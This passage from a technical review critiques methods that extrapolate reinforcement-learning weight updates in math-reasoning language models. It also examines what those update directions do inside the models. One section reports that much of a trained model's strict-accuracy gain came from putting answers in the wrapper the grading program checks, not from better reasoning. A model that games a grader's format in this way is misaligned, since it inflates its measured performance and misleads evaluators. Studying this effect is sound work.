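| DAPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 69.74 | 73.34 | 73.65 | 92% |
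| DAPO, Llama3-8B-Instruct after SFT | 51.46 | 56.75 | 56.83 | 99% |

Some published averages differ by up to 0.7 points from the actual averages of the scores they summarize. Recalculating them lowers GRPO's share to 59 percent and raises the 14-billion-parameter model's share to 84 percent.

Cai and colleagues report that AlphaRL retains more than 96 percent of the final performance, but this is again relative accuracy. The RLOO forecast reaches 95.5 percent of the final accuracy, but it started from a checkpoint that had already reached 91.4 percent. Forecasts from earlier checkpoints are weaker. After 10 percent of the DAPO run, AlphaRL raised the average from 40.55 to 46.47, which is 46 percent of the gain that the rest of the run produced.

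The forecast can also overshoot. After 60 percent of the poker run, the model solved 68 percent of MATH-500. AlphaRL's version solved 81 percent, but the run itself ended at 77 percent, so AlphaRL produced a better model than training did without accurately predicting the result of training.

### What AlphaRL takes from the finished run

Step 2 requires the accuracy of the fully trained model, which isn't available to someone who wants to skip the rest of the run. Cai and colleagues define relative accuracy in terms of that model, use the same term when they describe AlphaRL, and say that they fit the vectors to relative accuracies. One sentence mentions the model's "test accuracy on MATH-500", so a target of 1 could instead mean a perfect score, which would not require a finished run, but this reading is unlikely given how they describe the fit.

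Dividing all the accuracies by the same number doesn't change the fit, so the final accuracy affects only the target, which sets how far AlphaRL extrapolates. In the DAPO run, guessing a final accuracy of 85 percent instead of 80.95 would more than double the distance beyond the last checkpoint. In practice, somebody would have to guess or tune this target, although AlphaRL supposedly needs no hyperparameter tuning.

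MATH-500 also serves for both fitting and evaluation. The leak is small, since the fit uses one accuracy per checkpoint and never trains on the answers. Without MATH-500, the DAPO forecast raises average accuracy on the other five benchmarks from 39.88 to 47.87, and the fully trained model scores 47.86, so this result doesn't depend on MATH-500. The GRPO forecast does look better on the benchmark used for fitting, as it achieves slightly more than the whole remaining gain on MATH-500 but only half of the remaining gain on the other five.

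### RELEX

Wei and colleagues call their forecaster RELEX. It uses the trajectory direction D, and the training step serves as the clock:

1. For each matrix, compute D from the updates in an observation window, for example the first 75 steps.
2. Compute the coefficient cₜ of each update along D.
3. Fit a straight line to the coefficients by least squares.
4. Extend the line to the target step T and add the resulting multiple of D to the starting matrix.

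For example, suppose the coefficients at steps 25, 50 and 75 are 1.0, 2.0 and 3.6. The average step is 50 and the average coefficient is 2.2, so the slope and intercept are

$$a=\frac{(-25)(-1.2)+(0)(-0.2)+(25)(1.4)}{25^2+0^2+25^2}=0.052,\qquad b=2.2-0.052\times50=-0.4 .$$

At step 500, the line predicts a coefficient of 0.052 × 500 − 0.4 = 25.6, about seven times the last observed value. A line through only the starting model and step 75 would predict 3.6 × 500/75 = 24.

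Wei and colleagues argue that fitting all the checkpoints makes the slope more robust to noise than using only two. That is true if the noise is independent at each checkpoint. An error e in the last of 75 coefficients then shifts the forecast for step 500 by about 0.5e, compared with 6.7e for a line through two points. But noise from a training step stays in the weights at every later checkpoint. For a random walk with drift, the least-squares slope is slightly less accurate than the slope between the two end points, with a variance about 20 percent higher.

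### Going further in the same direction

Wei and colleagues compared RELEX with four other forecasters. ExPO, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, simply amplifies the update at the end of the window:

$$\hat W=W_{\text{cut}}+a\,(W_{\text{cut}}-W_0).$$

Raw weight extrapolation comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, the later version of their work on linear weight trajectories. It draws a line through two checkpoints and extends it:

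$$\hat W_T=W_{t_0}+\frac{T-t_0}{t_1-t_0}\,(W_{t_1}-W_{t_0}).$$

Logit extrapolation applies this formula to the two models' scores for each possible next token and leaves the weights alone. AlphaRL is the fourth.

All the methods used the first 15 percent of training for the two smaller models and 20 percent for the largest. The averages cover MATH and five harder competition benchmarks.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | MATH, 4B | MATH, 8B | Average, 1.5B | Average, 4B | Average, 8B |
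|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.2 | 64.0 | 73.9 | 19.1 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| Full training | 71.5 | 85.5 | 88.5 | 28.4 | 42.3 | 47.1 |
| Logit extrapolation | 64.9 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 25.0 | 36.7 | 40.7 |
| AlphaRL | 67.3 | 80.7 | 85.0 | 26.3 | 36.6 | 41.5 |
| ExPO | 67.7 | 82.7 | 85.5 | 27.2 | 39.8 | 41.7 |
| Raw weight extrapolation | 70.4 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 28.3 | 40.3 | 43.7 |
| RELEX | 71.6 | 85.6 | 87.4 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 46.2 |

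AlphaRL doesn't beat ExPO for any of the three models, either on MATH or on average. ExPO doesn't use singular vectors, regression or accuracies, so these results give no reason to think that tracking u₁ helps the forecast. Cai and colleagues compared AlphaRL only with real checkpoints, and that comparison can't separate the benefit of the tracking from the benefit of a larger update.

Wei and colleagues describe the two checkpoints as the starting model and an intermediate one, so t₀ seems to be 0. In that case, raw weight extrapolation, like ExPO, only amplifies the observed update. It multiplies the update by T/t₁, which is 6.7 for a jump from step 75 to step 500. ExPO multiplies the same update by 1 + a, but the paper does not give the value of a. Since both methods would move the weights in the same direction, ExPO's lower scores would come from how far it moves them.

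Raw weight extrapolation is a fairer baseline for RELEX. RELEX beats it on MATH by 1.2, 2.8 and 0.2 points for the three models. If the test used all 5,000 problems in MATH's test set, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so only the 2.8-point lead, for the 4-billion-parameter model, is clear. RELEX leads by 1.7 to 2.7 points on the six-benchmark average, but some of those benchmarks are exams with only 30 problems, so their scores are less precise.

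The two methods are also more similar than their descriptions suggest. In a random walk observed for 75 steps, D has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the last observed update, and the two forecasts for step 500 differ in length by less than 5 percent. RELEX removes about a fifth of the observed update's energy and then, like the other method, mostly extends the update in the same direction.

The comparison omits the simplest baseline, the last real checkpoint in the window. RELEX's own forecasts for step 100 suggest roughly how accurate that checkpoint would be. From 75 observed steps, they score 67.8 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 79.6 percent for the 4-billion-parameter model, which correspond to 84 and 73 percent of the total gain. If the real checkpoints at step 75 were about as good, most of the improvement happened before the forecasts began, and AlphaRL's 67.3 percent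 may be no better than stopping training at step 75.

### The effect of rank and of the fitted curve

Wei and colleagues varied the parts of RELEX on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with a window of 75 steps. The table shows accuracy on MATH.

| Variant | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1, straight line | 67.8 | 70.0 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| Rank 5 | 67.0 | 68.4 | 69.9 | 69.8 | 70.6 |
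| Rank 10 | 67.4 | 68.8 | 69.6 | 70.1 | 70.5 |
| Raw weights | 67.4 | 68.5 | 69.8 | 70.4 | 70.7 |
| Rank 1, cubic polynomial | 66.9 | 17.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Rank 1, neural network | 67.2 | 69.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 | 72.1 |

They conclude that the projection onto D removes noise that extrapolation would otherwise amplify. Rank 1 is ahead of ranks 5 and 10 and the raw weights at every step, but its lead at step 500 is only about one point, and the evidence comes from one model and one window.

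If the raw variant fits a least-squares line to every weight, it is the same as keeping all 75 directions, because fitting a line to a sum gives the sum of the fitted lines. In that case, going from rank 5 to rank 75 has no visible effect. The higher-rank forecasts also move farther from the starting model because they add movement along more directions. Shortening them to the length of the rank-1 forecast would show whether the added directions are harmful or the step is too long.

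The cubic polynomial fails because its cubic term grows about 300-fold between steps 75 and 500. A flexible curve might still help, since the neural network gives the best result in the table at step 500.

### Choosing the window and the target step

The size of the observation window matters more than the rank. The table shows RELEX's accuracy on MATH at two target steps.

| Window | 1.5B, step 500 | 1.5B, step 1,000 | 4B, step 500 | 4B, step 1,000 | 8B, step 500 | 8B, step 1,000 |
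|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 steps | 70.8 | 66.3 | 84.1 | 78.3 | 84.7 | 22.7 |
| 75 steps | 71.6 | 68.4 | 85.6 | 73.6 | 87.0 | 50.4 |
| 100 steps | 70.4 | 71.2 | 85.0 | 61.3 | 87.7 | 82.4 |
| 125 steps | 70.9 | 71.6 | 83.7 | 50.9 | 87.5 | 85.6 |

The main comparison used windows of 75, 75 and 100 steps, the best for the three models at step 500. Wei and colleagues do not describe a separate set of problems for choosing these windows, so the scores in that comparison are somewhat optimistic. Averaged over the four windows, RELEX scores 70.9, 84.6 and 86.7 at step 500. These averages are still higher than the published scores for raw weight extrapolation on the two smaller models, but not on the largest. Raw extrapolation might also improve with a better window.

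The target step also comes from the finished run. Wei and colleagues trained each model until its accuracy levelled off, which took 500 steps. A straight line never levels off, so the user has to choose the stopping step. AlphaRL takes the same kind of information from the final accuracy. For the largest model, the 87.4 percent in the main comparison matches the score of the forecast for step 750, while the forecast for step 500 scored 87.7. The difference is small and doesn't favour RELEX.

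In Wei and colleagues' results, all three models extrapolated from a 50-step window score lower at step 1,000 than at step 100, where they scored 67.7, 79.8 and 84.6 percent. The 8-billion-parameter model falls to 22.7 percent, below the 73.9 percent it scored before training. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which mentions observing 50 steps and extrapolating to step 1,000 "with continued improvement".

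Amplified noise would explain why longer windows help the smallest and largest models, since a longer window means a smaller multiplier. But the 4-billion-parameter model's long-range forecasts get steadily worse as the window grows. Wei and colleagues suggest that the dominant direction is less stable in some models than in others. Alternatively, the coefficients may have started changing faster after step 50, so that longer windows gave steeper lines and larger overshoots. The lengths of the forecast updates would help distinguish these explanations.

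### A learned predictor

Chen and colleagues, who found that the leading component doesn't evolve linearly, replaced the straight line with a small neural network. Their method, NExt, has five steps:

1. Train with GRPO and a rank-64 LoRA adapter for 150 steps, and save a checkpoint every 10 steps.
2. For each matrix and checkpoint, compute the change since the start, the change since the previous checkpoint and the change over the next 50 steps. Keep only the leading component of each.
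3. Train the network to predict the leading component of the next 50 steps' change from those of the two earlier changes.
4. Apply the network to the last checkpoint, multiply the predicted change by 1.5 and add it to the weights.
5. Continue with 100 steps of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The network learns from only ten examples per matrix because the last five checkpoints have no checkpoint 50 steps later. It predicts the singular vectors separately, so unaligned signs could also make its predictions worse.

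NExt was tested on four Qwen2.5 Instruct models alongside AlphaRL and raw weight extrapolation (called RL-Extra in the paper), with 250 training steps for each method. The scores are averages over two mathematics benchmarks for the two smaller models and five for the larger ones.

| Model | Full GRPO, 250 steps | Full GRPO, 400 steps | LoRA GRPO, 400 steps | AlphaRL, 250 steps | Raw weight extrapolation, 250 steps | NExt, 250 steps |
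|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 18.9 | 21.1 | 20.8 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| 3B | 29.5 | 30.7 | 29.4 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 31.0 |
| 7B | 23.1 | 24.0 | 23.5 | 21.6 | 22.7 | 24.2 |
| 14B | 26.3 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 28.3 |

NExt slightly outperforms 400 steps of ordinary training while using 37.5 percent fewer steps. On a server with four A800 processors, it cut the 3-billion-parameter model's training time from 18.7 to 11.7 hours. On three of the four models, AlphaRL does worse than both raw weight extrapolation and ordinary training for the same number of steps. This result agrees with the comparison by Wei and colleagues.

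NExt ends with 100 steps of real training, so its final scores don't measure the forecast alone. Chen and colleagues also report the accuracy immediately after the jump, which was 18.8 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 29.1 percent for the 3-billion-parameter one. At that point, the models had trained for 150 steps and were about as accurate as full GRPO after 250. The jump helped with multipliers between 0.5 and 2.5, but larger ones made accuracy fluctuate strongly.

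NExt scores 0.7 to 1.6 points higher than LoRA training for 400 steps, which even a perfect forecast can't easily explain. NExt combines 250 real steps with a 50-step prediction multiplied by 1.5, which corresponds to about 75 steps of progress, for a total of about 325. The differences may be partly chance, or the jump may help for a reason other than anticipating the run. Replacing the network's prediction with the last update, scaled up to the same length, would show whether the network contributes anything. Removing either of the network's two inputs lowered accuracy, but that only compares versions of the network with each other.

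### Alternating training with extrapolation

Collapse is less likely if real training regularly corrects the direction. Wang and colleagues first tested single jumps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. When they extended the line from step 0 through step 300 to later steps, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about step 900, three times the observed distance, and then declined. They attribute the decline to errors in the estimated slopes, which grow with the distance.

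They then alternated short stretches of training with extrapolated steps. In one schedule, the model trained for 20 steps, and the method then repeated the average change per step another 100 times. After 180 real steps, the model solved more than 38 percent of the AIME problems. Ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach that level, 6.1 times as many. A more conservative schedule, which alternated 100 real steps with 100 extrapolated ones, reached 40 percent after 900 real steps, a 1.6-fold reduction in training steps.

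These ratios also show how much real training each extrapolated step replaced. In the faster schedule, 180 real steps make up nine cycles, or 1,080 steps counting the jumps, so the extrapolated steps were about as effective as real ones. In the cautious schedule, 900 real steps achieved as much as about 1,440 would have without extrapolation, so each extrapolated step replaced only about 0.6 of a real one.

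Small differences in accuracy change the savings a lot, because ordinary training progressed slowly. Its AIME score rose from 33.9 to 34.9 percent between steps 400 and 800, so one point corresponds to 400 steps. The alternating method's advantage looks more modest when both methods are compared at the same number of real steps. The method averaged 43.8 percent over four benchmarks after 200 steps, against 42.1 for ordinary training, and 46.8 against 45.9 after 1,200.

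Wang and colleagues found that logit extrapolation scored 44.6 percent on AIME 2024, while the trained baseline scored 41.9 percent. The method did much worse in the comparison by Wei and colleagues, where it had the lowest MATH scores. The two groups used different models, checkpoints and distances, so either result could depend on the setup.

### The drift behind a successful forecast

If a forecast checkpoint is more accurate than the last observed one, that is evidence that the weights drift persistently in a useful direction. Part of the early update must keep raising accuracy when it is extended several-fold, even if the rest is noise.

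Wang and colleagues offer a reason why such a drift might exist. They analyse a simplified GRPO objective without clipping or the penalty for drift, and assume that the model stays so close to its starting point that the gradients of its log-probabilities barely change. The expected gradient is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}\;v_R ,$$

where p is the proportion of correct answers and v_R is the average gradient of the log-probability of correct answers in the starting model. The direction v_R is fixed, so training keeps reinforcing whatever the starting model's correct answers have in common. The speed is not fixed, since the square root rises from 0.5 to 2 as p rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Even under these assumptions, a straight path wouldn't imply steady progress along it, although the Adam optimizer would even out some of the difference. The error bound also grows with the distance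 from the starting model, so the argument is weakest for the long jumps.

Even an accurate forecast can't show whether the drift makes the model more likely to check intermediate steps, for example, or only more likely to state the result in the expected form.

A forecast model can match the real one's score while solving different problems. RELEX scores 71.6 percent on MATH and full training scores 71.5 percent, which guarantees only that at least 43.1 percent of the problems are solved by both models. Comparing their answers problem by problem, with two real runs from different random seeds as a reference, would show how much of the trained behaviour the forecast reproduces. Even close agreement would not show which computation inside the model had changed.

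## Finding out what the direction does in the model

Researchers can examine the inside of the model to find which inputs activate a leading component's v₁ and what effect adding its u₁ to the output has. They can't learn either from benchmark scores. In the few models they have examined this way, much of the accuracy gain depends on the first words of the answer.

### From a vector to a change in the text

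The output matrix of the attention part and the down matrix of the MLP add their results to a token's running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. The output head reads this vector after the last layer, so the u₁ of either matrix can be translated into words:

$$z = W_U(\gamma\odot u_1).$$

Here W_U is the output head, γ contains the scale factors of the final normalization, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The component promotes the tokens with the highest scores in z when v₁·h is positive and suppresses them when it is negative, so the list of words means little without the inputs. A full analysis has four steps:

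1. Run the model on real problems and record v₁·h at every token, to see where the component acts and with which sign.
2. Translate u₁ into vocabulary scores.
3. Add the component to the starting model, or remove it from the trained one, and check whether the next-token probabilities change as steps 1 and 2 predict.
4. Let the altered models write complete answers, and compare the text as well as the scores.

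Step 2 ignores everything that later layers do with u₁, so it is most reliable near the end of the network. It also applies to only two of the seven matrices in a layer, since the others don't write to the residual stream. For a query matrix, the nearest equivalent is to compare u₁ with the keys of particular tokens, which shows what the model would attend to more.

### The words that training changes

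Cai and colleagues had an RL-trained model write a solution, always taking its most probable token, and then checked at each position whether the starting model would have picked the same token. The starting model's choice differed far more often when the solution came from a model trained by SFT or distillation. This is partly expected, because SFT and distillation train a model to imitate text that the starting model didn't write.

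The two models disagreed on two kinds of tokens: words that open an answer, such as "Alright" and "Let", and words that appear where a solution changes approach or earlier steps are checked, such as "But" and "Wait". Adding only the rescaled leading components to the starting model removed many of the disagreements.

Cai and colleagues then cut off the single-component model's solutions after a few tokens and let the starting model finish them. With the first 20 tokens, about one sentence, the starting model came close to the accuracy of the model with the full update. In the example they print, the sentence begins "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me" and contains no mathematics. Without it, the starting model begins "To solve the problem", takes a ratio to be 1/3 instead of 2/3 and gets the area wrong. The RL-trained model opens with the "Alright" sentence, tries coordinates,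 reaches a contradiction, switches to vectors and finds the correct area, 8. The single-component model opens the same way and also gets 8.

They conclude from these results that the component activates ways of reasoning that the starting model already had. However, a prefix written for one problem could contain a hint about that problem, even if the printed example doesn't. Using the same sentence for every problem would rule this out.

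### A fixed opening in Olmo-3-7B

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, started the model's response to every problem with the same opening. They chose the opening without using any correct answers. For each of 20 openings that the base model was likely to write, they sampled 16 continuations to each of 30 problems, then kept the opening whose final answers agreed most often. For Olmo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, they selected a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, under a different prompt, they selected "Alright" and a comma.

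The fixed opening raised Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 42.2 to 77.9 percent, compared with 75.0 percent for Ai2's RL-trained version. On Qwen3-14B, the opening raised accuracy from 72.2 to 86.6 percent, and GRPO raised it to 86.8 percent.

The model usually starts with a full stop because the last sentence of the prompt lacks one. In a sample of uncued answers with an overall accuracy of 41.5 percent, 29 percent continued with a blank line, and 71.6 percent of those were correct. Another 56 percent continued with a single line break, often followed by a bare answer or a restatement of the problem, and only 24.8 percent of those were correct. A training method that only made the model always continue with a blank line could therefore raise accuracy to about 72 percent without improving the solutions themselves. When Wang and colleagues forced the blank line on every problem, accuracy was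 76.6 percent.

Reinforcement learning moved probability in just this way. The probability of the full opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo, and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. Given the same preceding text, the RL-trained model and the base model differed most at the first two tokens and made similar predictions after that. Wang and colleagues also let one Olmo model write the opening and another write the rest:

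| Opening written by | Rest written by | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base model | 41.7% |
| Base model | RL-trained model | 43.7% |
| RL-trained model | Base model | 77.7% |
| RL-trained model | RL-trained model | 75.1% |

The third row shows that on this benchmark the base model can write everything after the opening as well as the trained model can. The second row is weaker evidence. Each opening ran to the first blank line plus two more tokens, so the base model's opening could already contain a wrong final answer, which even a better reasoner would have trouble correcting.

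The fixed opening recovers less of the gain on harder problems. The last column below shows the improvement from the opening divided by the improvement in Ai2's RL-trained model.

| Benchmark | Base | Base with fixed opening | RL-trained | Gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 109% |
| AMC 2023 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 81% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 70% |
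| AIME 2025 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 30.0 | 60% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 49% |

Each AIME exam has only 30 problems, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the results on all four harder benchmarks suggest that reinforcement learning gave this model something that the opening alone doesn't supply. An opening is enough only on MATH-500, the benchmark on which Cai and colleagues vary the number and size of the components.

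"Okay" has this effect because of the model's earlier training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, which follows general pretraining, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples begin with the word. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of this data and repeated the mid-training. When answers began with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500, compared with 2.4 percent for a model trained on the original text. The model trained on the edited text scored 38.3 percent with "Okay", apparently because pretraining had already linked that word to reasoning.

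The effect also depends on position. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38 percent to about 70 percent, while inserting it at the third to sixth paragraph lowered accuracy to between 23 and 30 percent. A component that promotes "Okay" therefore has to act at the right moment to raise accuracy, so its v₁ matters as much as its u₁.

None of the openings tested helped Llama-3.1-8B much. The best ones added 2 to 3 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions.

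### Reading the update as words

Wang and colleagues also translated singular vectors into vocabulary scores. They took the vectors from the weight update in their own GRPO run on Olmo-3-7B, which used rank-64 LoRA. In the down matrix of the last layer, the two largest components held 55.9 percent of the update's energy. With suitable signs, their output directions scored highest for variants of "Okay" and for blank lines, and lowest for punctuation and other openers such as "The".

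They then checked which components act when the model is about to write its first token. For component i, the average strength is

$$f_i=E\big[(\sigma_i\,v_i\cdot h)^2\big],$$

where the average runs over problems and h is the base model's input to the matrix at that point. The participation ratio of these strengths averaged 1.62 for the down matrices and 1.56 for the attention output matrices. If all 64 components had the same size and random orientations, the ratio for a single input would be about 21. At this moment, one or two components per matrix therefore do nearly all the work.

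The combined reading of the two most active components also changes with depth. In layers 3, 7 and 11, the top tokens are unrelated fragments such as "ogi" and "Vera". Blank lines appear at layer 15, and "Okay" is the top token in most of the later layers listed. The early components may still contribute to the opening, since later layers can turn their output into a form that the vocabulary reading would detect.

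This is the most direct evidence so far about what large components of an RLVR update do, but it comes from LoRA. Full training might spread the same change over more components. The measurement was also made at the first token, so it finds the components that shape the opening. Measuring in the middle of a calculation might pick out others.

A second experiment shows how little an update has to contain. Wang and colleagues built a weight change by hand for a single matrix, the down matrix of the last layer. Let G be the gradient of the opening's log-probability with respect to this matrix, and let C = E[hhᵀ] describe the matrix's inputs on ordinary text. They looked for the change that raises the opening's probability most while altering the outputs on ordinary text by no more than a fixed amount:

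$$\max_{\Delta W}\ \langle G,\Delta W\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad E\lVert\Delta W\,h\rVert^2\le\epsilon^2 .$$

The solution is proportional to GC⁻¹. The factor C⁻¹ shrinks the change along input directions that are common in ordinary text. G was computed from only 10 problems, and the edit was scaled until the opening's probability reached 0.95.

The edited models were about as accurate as the base models with a fixed opening. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose on ordinary web text by 0.04 percent in the edited Olmo model and by 0.41 percent after reinforcement learning.

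No attention layer comes after this matrix, so the edit can influence the rest of the solution only through the tokens the model writes. The edit contains nothing about algebra or geometry, yet it produces roughly the whole gain on MATH-500. A leading component could also produce such a gain without containing any mathematical skill, so the high recovery rates in the substitution test don't show that it contains any.

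Applying the vocabulary reading to Cai and colleagues' own components would show whether they work this way. A further check, based on the chicken experiment, could start reinforcement learning from a model that has learned to associate "Chicken" with reasoning and in which "Okay" has become improbable. The leading output directions should then favour "Chicken".

### Why LoRA agrees on the output side

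In Ye and colleagues' comparison, rank-1 LoRA matched full training better on the output side than on the input side. LoRA's usual initialization offers a simpler explanation for this asymmetry than the idea that learning to reason always adds the same output direction but in response to different inputs.

Write the rank-1 update as baᵀ. At the start, a is a random vector and b is zero. If G is now the matrix of change that would raise the reward fastest, the gradients are

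$$\nabla_b = G\,a,\qquad \nabla_a = G^{\top}b .$$

Since b starts at zero, a has no gradient at first. If one component σu₁v₁ᵀ dominates G, then Ga ≈ σ(v₁·a)u₁, so b begins to grow along u₁ whatever the random a is. The task therefore determines the update's output direction, while its input direction is still the random initial a.

Later, the gradient does pull a towards v₁, but slowly. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs, a common initialization gives the entries of a a typical size of 0.009. With the settings of the Olmo run, a learning rate of 0.00001 for 300 steps, each entry can move by roughly 0.003 at most. Even if every step went in the same direction, the cosine between a and v₁ would end at only about 0.25.

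Two updates can behave similarly even when the cosine between their input directions is low. At the start of an answer, inputs from different problems share much because the prompts end with the same words. Any v with a steady dot product with that shared part can trigger the same output. Comparing the two corrections ΔWh on the same real inputs would therefore be more informative than comparing v₁ with a. This also affects the Olmo readings, because rank-64 LoRA confines all 64 input directions to a space that starts out random and turns slowly. The output directions are easier to interpret.

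### Scaling the update towards an existing mode

Qwen3 models already have two modes. In thinking mode, the model writes long reasoning between an opening and a closing marker before it answers. In non-thinking mode, the prompt already contains an empty pair of markers, and the model answers directly. In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three of these models with GRPO in non-thinking mode, again with rank-64 LoRA.

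The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 17 to 43 percent on 90 AIME problems. Its answers grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and reflective words such as "wait" rose from 1.3 to 13 per answer. The original model solves 74 percent of the problems in thinking mode, so the training may simply have carried some of that behaviour into non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues call this "thinking leakage".

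To test this, the researchers multiplied the whole update by a factor c and used the weights W₀ + cΔW without further training. With the final update, from step 67, accuracy rose as high as 72 percent. With the update from step 15, it reached 68 percent, far above the 43 percent at the end of the actual training run. No value of c raised accuracy above the 74 percent reached in thinking mode.

The enlarged updates also made the model write the closing marker, even though the prompt had already closed the thinking block. With the final update at c = 3, the model did this in 51 percent of its answers, whereas the original model never did it in 1,260 non-thinking answers. The marker's median position was 91 percent of the way through the text, almost exactly where it comes in thinking mode. Neither the prompt nor the reward required the marker, so this is good evidence that the update points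 towards thinking mode.

This could explain why some forecasts outperform the training run they are meant to predict. Multiplying an early update might bring out a better mode that the model already has, without anticipating what training would learn later. But the forecasting experiments used other models, and nobody has tested this explanation on them.

Enlarging an update shows where it points, but not what the trained model relies on at normal size. For that, Zhu and colleagues exchanged part of the internal state between the two 8-billion-parameter models as one of them wrote its answer. They had the original model read the same text once with the thinking prompt and once with the non-thinking prompt. At each layer, they then took the average difference and seven further directions that captured most of the remaining differences. If the columns of Q are these eight directions, the exchange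 is

$$h \leftarrow h + QQ^{\top}(h_{\text{other}}-h).$$

Everything outside the eight directions stays unchanged. With two answers per problem, the original model solved 34 of 180 problems and the trained model solved 74.

| Exchanged directions | Share of the gain removed from the trained model | Share transferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Eight that separate the modes | 75% | 50% |
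| Eight with the most variance | 22% | 25% |
| Eight random ones | −3% | 10% |

In a sample this size, 10 percent of the gain is only four answers, but the first set clearly had a larger effect than the others. The average difference alone, which is a single direction, removed just 22 percent of the gain. So even if one component per weight matrix is enough to produce a gain, its effect on the model's internal state can spread over several directions.

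The change works partly by weakening a signal from the prompt. A few attention heads (parallel units of the attention part, each with its own queries, keys and values) attend to the empty pair of markers. Blocking this attention in the 5 percent of heads where it was strongest moved the original model most of the way to its thinking mode. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the output of just one such head with the trained model's version, the model's internal state made 44 percent of the shift towards thinking mode. A vocabulary reading could miss this mechanism if the change lies in the query and key matrices.

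Zhu and colleagues also suggest why rewarding correct answers would have this effect. Correct answers resembled thinking-mode text slightly more than wrong answers to the same question did. One gradient step with the real advantages moved the model's internal state slightly towards thinking mode, while a step with advantages shuffled within each group moved it slightly away. Training can therefore select a style that the reward does not directly score, as long as that style makes correct answers more frequent.

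### Following features through training

A sparse autoencoder can search for changes that have no ready-made comparison such as a thinking mode. This small network learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature responds to something recognizable, such as units of measurement or the start of a new paragraph.

Separately trained autoencoders number their features differently, which makes it hard to compare checkpoints. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses one autoencoder for the starting model and all the checkpoints of a GRPO run, so feature 4,974, for example, refers to the same direction throughout. The paper applies this method mainly to a layer near the output of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

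Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew responded to arithmetic signs, formula delimiters, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Those that shrank related more to things mentioned in the problem, such as objects and units. Features close to the output tend to relate to the next token, so searching there may bias the findings towards format.

Du and colleagues graded the answers for strict accuracy, which requires the correct result inside the answer wrapper used in training, and for lenient accuracy, which ignores the wrapper. They then added the directions of the amplified features to the starting model's internal state at every token.

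| Model | Strict accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with added features | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Lenient accuracy changed only modestly. Most of the gain on the strict measure therefore came from presenting results so that the grading program could find them. (The abstract says that the added features recover about 80 percent of the gain, but the figures in the table give 114 percent.)

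After 2,000 more steps, however, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, an improvement that the wrapper can't explain. About 86 percent of the growth in the amplified features had happened within the first 50 steps, while the improvements associated with reasoning came more slowly. If other runs follow the same course, a direction estimated from the first 50 or 75 steps will mostly describe the format, and a successful forecast will mostly extend the change in format.

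Du and colleagues also found a small set of arithmetic features whose removal substantially reduced mathematical accuracy. Removing comparable sets of format features or random features had almost no effect. The features that training amplified most are thus largely different from those the calculation depends on.

The arithmetic features also can't necessarily be supplied from outside the model. An arithmetic feature has to become active at particular tokens, with a strength that fits the calculation, and adding its direction everywhere at a constant strength can't reproduce that. A component of a weight update is more flexible because v₁·h changes from token to token, but each matrix still has only one rule for when the component is active.

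### Existing ability or new ability

These findings bear on a wider dispute about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more likely to use what it can already do. Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k .$$

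Training can make a model more reliable on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems with probability 0.1, then after training solve the first with probability 0.9 and never solve the second. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 10 to 45 percent. But with 64 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

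Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that RL-trained models don't exceed their base models on pass@k, and concluded that RLVR mainly sharpens the choice among solutions that the base model already produces. According to Du and colleagues' summary of the dispute, however, Wen and colleagues (2025) argue that RLVR does encourage correct reasoning, and Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that prolonged training can extend what a model can solve. Random rewards have also improved some models, which supports the view that the ability was already latent in them.

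Du and colleagues' own test supports Yue and colleagues' view for easy problems. They took 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, always choosing its most probable token, got wrong before training and right afterwards. When sampled 64 times on each problem, the untrained model solved all 29 at least once and was right in 23.5 percent of attempts on average, so these problems were already within its ability.

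Wang and colleagues' results for 16 attempts are less one-sided.

| Model and benchmark | Base, pass@16 | Base with fixed opening | RL-trained |
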